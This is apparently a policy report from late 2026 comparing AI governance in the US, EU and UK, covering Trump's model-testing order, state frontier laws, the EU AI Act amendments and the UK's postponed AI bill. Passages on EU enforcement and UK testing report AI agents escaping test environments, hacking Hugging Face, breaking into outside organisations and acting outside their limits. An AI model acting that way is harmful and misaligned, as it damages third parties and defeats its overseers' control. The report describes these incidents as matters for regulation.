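Much of the order concerns the defence of government computer systems. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the work of fixing them. The procedure for testing models is in section 3. As the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, sets it out, it has these steps:

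1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA and White House advisers. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
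4. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline at any stage. The order sets no standard that a model must pass and does not specify what happens if testers find something alarming. The 30-day period comes before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports generally described it as a period before public release.

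Section 3 ends with the clause the administration has cited most often, which bars anyone from reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release an AI model.

Biden required developers to report their own test results, but Trump's order invites them to let government experts test the model. The order also selects models by their capabilities, whereas Biden used training compute, and it covers only cyber abilities, not biological weapons or loss of human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these changes as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security.

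A small model that is good at hacking can qualify under this test. The benchmarks are secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. The Research Service also says that the order provides no new funding and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse. CISA, which shares responsibility for the benchmarks, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

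### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to write the framework for carrying out these steps. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on schedule. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but it has not published the text. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, was unsure whether the companies had seen a final version or a draft.

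Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered frontier model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework defines neither condition clearly. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit employees' use of it. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) suggests, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which most AI rules overlook. Nolan also reports that officials want models that are nearly ready for launch, not early versions.

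The framework excludes open models, whose weights anybody can download. It therefore does not cover the Chinese open models that most worry US officials. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which fell below Biden's threshold, would also have been exempt from Trump's review. Developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

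Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that, five weeks after the meeting, people involved still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or which models counted. One of them summed up the official definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The order had told officials to settle these questions by August. The framework also had no standard for reporting incidents to the public, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

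In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether the framework lets developers share models with foreign governments. Outsiders can't tell which models, if any, the NSA director has designated since August. The best evidence of how reviews work comes from June and July, before the framework existed.

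### Whether the testing is voluntary

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone in response.

The department's letter applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the department had this power, because a chatbot user never receives the model itself. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with officials on the models' security.

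OpenAI, which was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time, gave the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for this instead of the open launch the company had planned. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it. Google gave the government early access to a cyber model later that month. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta* that the White House was also pressing Meta to sign an agreement.

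The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the programme is voluntary in name only. In its view, the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and the lack of public rules would let a president favour allies or punish enemies. The think tank is close to the Democrats, but the policy also has critics on the right. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan's readers to expect something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

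The administration describes the same policy as a partnership. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with a president "working hand-in-hand with American industry". The administration justifies the new testing by arguing that growing AI capabilities raise security problems that government and companies have to handle together. It also denies picking winners and losers. Anthropic welcomed the order when Trump signed it.

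The no-licence clause and the action against Anthropic are legally compatible, although the think tank sees a stark contradiction between them. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and another part of the order preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export controls. The clause is therefore a much weaker protection than it appears. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system not authorised by statute. But a developer whose product is off the market would lose customers while waiting for a ruling.

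One forced withdrawal and one delayed launch show that the government can get what it wants without a licensing system. A better test of that power would be a developer refusing to take part and releasing a powerful model anyway, but no large American developer is known to have tried this.

### State laws on frontier models

California passed the first American state law aimed at frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which it then amended to resemble California's law. The table compares both laws with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk.

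| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Developer must publish its plan and follow it | Developer must publish its plan and follow it |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office, without undue delay | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the state within 72 hours |
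| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the substance of all three measures into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, describes this plan as "reverse federalism".

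These laws bring parts of the United States closer to the EU on frontier models. A developer in California has to plan for catastrophic risks, publish the plan and report serious incidents to a public authority, none of which federal law requires. Developers can use much of the same paperwork in California and the EU. The JD Supra analysis reports that many people regard SB 53 as a de facto national standard, which is plausible because the leading developers are Californian companies and are unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state.

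SB 53 and the RAISE Act resemble the EU's AI Act only in part. California's compute threshold is the one in Biden's revoked order, so the developer of the model with 400 billion parameters would have duties in Europe but not in California. The European Commission can demand access to a model or take it off the market, but neither state can. The states' fines are also small for companies of this size. Neither state law covers the uses that most of the AI Act regulates, such as hiring, credit and education. Colorado's law, which the federal government has challenged in court, is closer to the AI Act in this respect.

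### Where preemption stands in Congress

Congress had not preempted the state laws by early December 2026. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which requires support from both parties, so the 2026 proposals have offered some federal regulation in exchange for preemption.

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would set transparency and security-testing rules for frontier models and preempt certain state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would give a civilian agency oversight of frontier models. She objected to an arrangement "buried inside the national security apparatus".

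Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would openly write into law the blocking power that critics accuse the administration of using without a statute. Some developers also want binding rules. The Decoder reported that OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, independent audits and whistleblower protection. OpenAI would benefit from a single federal law, but its proposal is stricter than anything Trump has signed.

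Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. A bill that only removes state AI laws, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, now has little chance of passing. A bill with stricter AI rules would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

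## What the EU enforced, postponed and changed in the AI Act

The EU kept to the AI Act's timetable for banned practices and general-purpose models, but postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. Companies that sell CV-screening software, for example, do not have to meet the Act's main duties until December 2027.

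### Which dates moved

The table compares the dates in the original Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), with those in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 | New |
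| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Machine-readable marks, for generative systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months later |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
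| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |

The high-risk duties that formed the Act's original core do not yet apply, although the rules for general-purpose models, a late addition, are now in force.

The exemption for systems already on the market could make the delay much longer for some products. Under the Omnibus, a single unit sold before the duties start exempts every later unit of the same type and model, unless the design changes significantly. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties. But software changes often, so many sellers will lose the exemption with their next big update.

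### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A developer of a general-purpose model can work out its own way of meeting the Act's duties or sign the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

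The Code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory describes its model on a standard form, keeps the form up to date, and gives the relevant parts to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office. Under the copyright chapter, a signatory's web crawlers must obey a site's machine-readable instructions to stay out. The signatory must also take reasonable steps to stop its model from reproducing protected works, and give rightsholders a way to complain.

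The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It asks the developer to

1. write a framework that sets out in advance which risks it will accept, and send it to the AI Office;
2. examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
3. test the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff;
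4. compare the results with the limits in its framework, add safeguards, and hold the model back if the risk is still too high;
5. protect the model's weights against theft;
6. give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release;
7. monitor the model in use and report serious incidents.

A signatory has two days to file a first incident report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious damage to health or property.

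The first step leaves the most important decision, where to set the required risk limits, to the developer. Two signatories can therefore test equally dangerous models, apply different limits and both comply with the Code. The AI Office can challenge a framework it finds too lax, but it has no official figure for tolerable risk to compare it with.

More than 20 companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright part an overreach, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty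 and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

Refusing to sign the Code is legal and carries no fine, but it has practical disadvantages. Under the Commission's guidelines, a non-signatory should explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and expect more requests for information. Meta also could not rely on the year of leniency that the AI Office promised signatories. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

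The Omnibus slightly reduced the pressure to sign the Code. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could have approved the Code by a formal act giving it general validity across the EU. The amending law removed that power on the ground that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies. Signatories can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that they broke the law.

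A second code, on marking AI-generated content, has far more signatories. More than 180 organisations had signed it by early August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That number is weak evidence of support for the safety rules, because the marking code covers labels and watermarks and is open to many companies that do not develop large models.

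### How the Omnibus became law

The Act relies on technical standards to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests that a company can run. By late 2025, the European standards bodies had missed that year's deadline for writing them, and several member states had not appointed the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, but the law firm Paul, Weiss describes them as still a draft in July.

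The law cites these delays as the reason for moving the dates. Its preamble does not mention pressure from Washington, whose influence is disputed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had called for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models, but the Commission rejected a pause for those models.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, would have started the high-risk duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready. The law firm CMS notes that the proposal also set latest possible dates, in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council dropped the flexible start and made those dates fixed. Companies now know when to be ready, but the rules will no longer start earlier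 if the standards are finished early.

The negotiators changed much else:

| Matter | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training in AI | Governments encourage it, companies have no duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Listed systems that the provider judges harmless | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Using sensitive personal data to find bias | Allowed where necessary | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
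| Marks on output from existing generative systems | By February 2027 | By December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Moves to the machinery law |
| "Nudifier" apps | No new ban | Banned |

The negotiators had little time because, without a new law, the original high-risk duties would have applied on 2 August 2026. In its statement on the May deal, Parliament gave that date as the deadline for the changes. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, more than a quarter of those taking part. The amendments took effect six days before the deadline.

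### What the Omnibus eased

The largest exemption is for machinery. Makers of industrial robots and similar machines had complained that two EU laws covered the same safety risks. The Omnibus takes machinery out of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. The protection should therefore survive, but its content depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. For other products, such as medical devices and lifts, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing safety laws protect people as well as the Act would, and can then remove the overlapping duties.

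Another change narrows the definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product can be high-risk. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger somebody. An AI feature that adjusts a lift's schedule to shorten queues would normally not be high-risk, but one that stops the doors from closing on a passenger still would be.

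Smaller companies also get simpler forms. All small and medium-sized businesses can use a lighter version of the required quality management system, an option the original Act gave only to the very smallest. Some of these concessions, including the lower cap on fines, now cover "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the small-business category.

### The ban on nudifier apps

The new ban covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Parliament and the Council added the ban during the negotiations. It has applied since 2 December 2026, and violations carry the Act's highest fines.

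A provider can break the ban by selling an app made for the purpose, or by selling a general image generator that predictably and repeatedly produces such pictures and lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards can include refusing such requests, filtering the output and acting on reports of misuse. A provider has to respond when users find a way around its protections, but it does not have to make abuse impossible.

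Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. The law does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or medical uses, and it does not prevent developers from training models that could produce nudity. It also exempts authorised testing of whether a system can generate child abuse material. Without that exemption, developers might have had no legal way to check their safeguards.

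### What compliance costs

The Commission published its main estimates in April 2021, in the impact assessment for its first draft of the Act. It assumed that an average high-risk system was worth about €170,000.

| Cost | Who pays | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | Provider | €6,000–7,000 |
| Checking that the system complies | Provider | €3,000–7,500 |
| Human oversight | Organisation using the system | €5,000–8,000 a year |

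The provider's share is €9,000 to €14,500, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. This cost is noticeable but would rarely determine whether a product is worth making.

The figures leave out the biggest expense for a newcomer, which is setting up a quality management system. A study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up, then about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Large manufacturers usually have such a system already and can spread the cost over many products. A start-up with one hiring tool could spend more on the system than the tool is worth. The lighter version in the Omnibus addresses this problem, but how much it helps will depend on how much the Commission's guidelines let small companies leave out.

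All these figures predate the final text of the Act, and the total cost also depends on how many systems are high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, but the appliedAI Institute's sample suggests that the share could be much higher. The total cost could therefore be several times what the Commission first assumed. Clear guidelines on classification might save companies as much money as another delay.

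### Too little or too much

Critics from opposite sides attacked the Omnibus. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act regulates too much and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems. In her view, the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time. She is largely right about stand-alone high-risk systems, since a hiring tool launched in 2028 will face nearly the same requirements that legislators wrote in 2024. For makers of machinery, however, the Omnibus did considerably more than delay the requirements.

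EU legislators reply that they never meant to lower the Act's level of protection. The preamble presents the law as a response to missing standards and high compliance costs, and Parliament says it keeps the risk-based approach. This position is coherent, but it does not address the objection that the requirements themselves are wrong.

Civil rights groups objected that the EU was removing protections before anybody had tried them. In November 2025 more than 120 organisations called the Commission's wider digital package, which also covers data protection, the largest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The EU's data protection authorities took a more measured position in January 2026, supporting simpler rules but opposing an end to registration for systems that providers judge harmless. They also wanted to keep companies' duty to train staff and the stricter test for using sensitive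 data.

The final law moved considerably closer to the data protection authorities' position on all three points. Registration matters most, because without it there would be no public record when a provider wrongly exempts its own product. The delay is harder to defend against these critics. Applicants rejected by a badly designed hiring tool in 2027 will not be protected by the Act's high-risk rules, and the exemption for products already on sale will keep some tools outside those rules for longer. Supporters of the delay can argue that a duty without standards produces paperwork and legal risk more reliably than safety.

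### The powers the Commission gained in August 2026

As Tech Policy Press notes, the duties on general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines. A case can proceed through these steps:

1. The AI Office requests documents and other information. A developer that gives a false or incomplete answer can be liable to a fine.
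2. If the information is not enough, or the office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Commission can require the developer to comply or reduce a risk, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

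For any company with turnover above €500 million, the percentage gives the higher limit on the fine. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) treats the power to restrict a model's sale as part of the same change. A large developer could lose more money from being shut out of the EU market than from the fine. The developer can challenge a decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

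The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more control over finished AI systems. The office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company can end a case by offering commitments, which the office then makes binding. National authorities supervise most other systems, but the Commission has warned that enforcement depends on governments giving these authorities enough money and staff.

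The AI Office has a similar problem. Before the new powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, which has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. Whistleblowers may be especially useful because much of what the safety rules cover happens before the public sees a model.

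### Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that the Commission had started by asking selected developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers. She said others had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

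In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Commission's inquiries to incidents that summer in which AI models escaped from testing. An OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments they cannot break out of.

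*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission was more cautious, saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources also said that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisation. The Commission had not opened a formal case by 6 December, and an investigation could still end without a fine.

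### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The possible cases face a legal obstacle because both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's power can therefore argue that the Act does not cover an escaped test model, regardless of the damage it causes.

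Bloomberg's sources countered that the incidents could show that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold can also arise months before launch.

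Much may depend on whether the models were already on the EU market when they escaped. If one was, its developer already had the full set of duties and would struggle to describe the test as research before release. The exemption is a much stronger defence for a model that nobody outside the company could use yet. The Commission could still argue that the developer had managed the risks of its released models inadequately, but it would have to connect that failure to the escape.

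The Act separately excludes testing in real-world conditions from the research exemption. That exclusion probably helps the Commission less than it seems to, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agent to attack outsiders.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code of Practice, which commits signatories to managing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Having signed it, they would find it awkward to argue that the AI Office should have no say over internal testing. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to conduct that the law exempts, so the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide what the exemption covers.

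## The UK's sector-by-sector rules and its postponed AI bill

No British authority has powers over model developers like those the European Commission gained in August 2026. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the July 2024 election, but its government had not published a bill by early December 2026. Existing regulators apply older laws under the white paper's five principles, and AISI tests frontier models only with the developers' consent.

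Britain arrived at its current approach by repeatedly deciding to wait. Ritchie and colleagues report that in 2016 a Commons committee wanted further study before any regulation, and that in 2017 the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, argued against overarching rules for machine learning. In its 2021 AI strategy, the government promised to consider introducing rules that would apply across all sectors, but also to consider removing some existing ones. It then settled on the five principles.

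### How the frontier bill slipped

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation only for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, ministers said they would seek appropriate legislation but did not list a bill. They went further in a later reply to the Commons science committee. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary by SCL, a society of technology lawyers, says they agreed that AI needed its own legislation, promised to consult on it "shortly" and said they would put AISI on a statutory footing. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would come within the next year.

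On 13 January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and agreed to pursue all 50 of its recommendations. Most concerned data centres, computing power, skills and the use of AI in public services. One was that regulators should report each year on how they had helped AI-driven growth in their sectors. The plan made growth the government's main aim for AI, though it did not cancel the frontier bill.

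The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had planned to publish the bill before Christmas but had delayed it to align with the Trump administration, partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Its sources were unnamed Labour figures, and the government said it still intended to legislate. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that this bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament.

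That session began in 2026, but no AI bill followed. By then the government had also retreated from its promise about AISI. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament's human rights committee that he had seen "no reason to suggest" that the institute's design needed reform (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He preferred to identify particular harms and legislate for those. In a written answer that April, he said that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated where people use them (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but Labour's promise had been about the small remainder.

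### How the data regulator handled a chatbot

In 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to Snapchat. Britain had no AI law, but data protection law requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. The ICO, which enforces that law, could therefore examine whether Snap had properly assessed the risks before the launch.

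In October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that it had not properly assessed the chatbot's risks, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have required Snap to stop using British people's data for the chatbot. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment and showed the ICO its safeguards, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a final notice.

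In February 2024 the ICO used its full powers to order Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers at 38 leisure centres. The employers had not shown why they needed biometric data when they could have used something like ID cards, and had not offered staff a clear alternative.

These are real powers, and an order to stop can matter more to a company than a fine. But the ICO closed the Snap case more than a year after the chatbot's launch. It could examine how Snap handled personal data, but had no general remit to decide whether the chatbot's advice was safe. The case was also against Snap, which deployed the model, not OpenAI, which built it.

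Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the human rights committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system before it was deployed. He cited the conditions for automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, although that Act had relaxed the earlier limits on such decisions. He said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release. He did not mention medical devices, many of which need an outside assessment before sale whether or not they contain AI.

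### Which harms fall between regulators

In its September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee called the law "patchy and confused" and pointed out that no single body coordinates the regulators. Its report and Narayan's evidence identify several gaps:

- The Online Safety Act covers services where users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites. A chatbot that does none of these things can fall outside the Act, even if it discusses suicide with a child. Ministers sought powers in another bill to close this gap.
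- The Human Rights Act binds public authorities but not most private companies. Equality and data protection law cover some of the same harms, such as discrimination by an employer.
- People often do not know that AI affected a decision about them, so they have no reason to complain to a regulator.
- Developers can pass liability on to the companies that deploy their systems, which are often smaller and less able to find the fault.

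Nobody in government seems to have a full list of the gaps. The Commons science committee asked for one in 2023. When its current chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan about it in February 2026, he said he had not seen an analysis covering all of AI and could not speak for regulators outside his department. He cited online safety as a gap the government had found and acted on. That example supports the sector approach for problems a department already watches closely, but less so for harms that no department considers its responsibility.

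### The parliamentary committees' proposals

The human rights committee published its report on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others. The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers and a ban on inferring people's emotions, a practice the EU already restricts (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

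This would be a much bigger law than the one Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto, which concerned a few frontier developers. The committee wants to regulate the whole supply chain, which would bring in hiring software and police facial recognition. People who call for "the AI bill" may therefore want different laws, and a government can postpone one by pointing to the difficulty of the other. Kyle's broader bill of 2025 arguably delayed the narrower one in this way.

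The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has also proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The committee's report is a separate proposal, and the committee has Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and non-party members.

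Ministers answered the human rights committee on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline, and emphasised the role of existing regulators. Two days earlier another committee had also found the current system inadequate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the rules for frontier AI, among them that nobody in government can

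- demand access to a model;
- make a developer report an incident;
- stop a release.

It recommends new legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

Narayan defended voluntary testing in evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, but said that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported his position on 6 August, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and agents in AISI's tests had acted outside their limits. In September, Onwurah asked him in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month, Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the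 full range of potential interventions" under consideration. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

The best argument for the voluntary system is that companies have given AISI access to their models. Narayan said in July that AISI was already testing recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A law could also commit the UK to testing the wrong thing. eWeek points out that a testing requirement would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. Legislators writing the requirement in 2024 might well have covered only the model, and so missed the behaviour that worried them two years later.

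*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a proposal from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, argues that making AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. It still supports a narrow bill on frontier safety, with details such as compute thresholds and model access left to later rules. The need for flexibility is therefore a reason to leave such details out of a law, but only a weak reason to have no law.

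In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that expertise matters as much as legislation. He recalled that early laws protecting children in textile mills achieved little until Parliament created factory inspectors in 1833. But those inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, and AISI has no such right to examine a model.

Developers can withdraw voluntary access at any time, and some may never have given all they promised. According to Computer Weekly, MPs raised concerns in 2024 about reports that AISI could not test some models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park in 2023. Access has since improved, but a company has most reason to refuse it when it expects a bad result or when a rival is about to launch. The business committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any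 action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

The US government can also cut off British testers' access to models. As written, its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's newest models covered those testers. AISI was testing one of the models, Mythos 5, by late July, after the controls had ended. A British statute could not have overridden the controls. It could make testers' access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer might then delay releasing the model there, or not release it there at all.

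Some evidence supports that concern. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames regulation, but the UK had no frontier AI law, and its figure was only four percentage points lower than the EU's. A narrow duty to give testers access would probably add little delay for companies that already provide it.

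### New powers in a cyber security bill

The government may get some compulsory powers over AI developers without an AI bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres. In May 2026 an MP asked whether ministers would change the bill in response to AI-related vulnerabilities. According to Westminster Brief, the minister cited AISI's early access to Anthropic's Mythos and said the government would keep the matter under review. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI.

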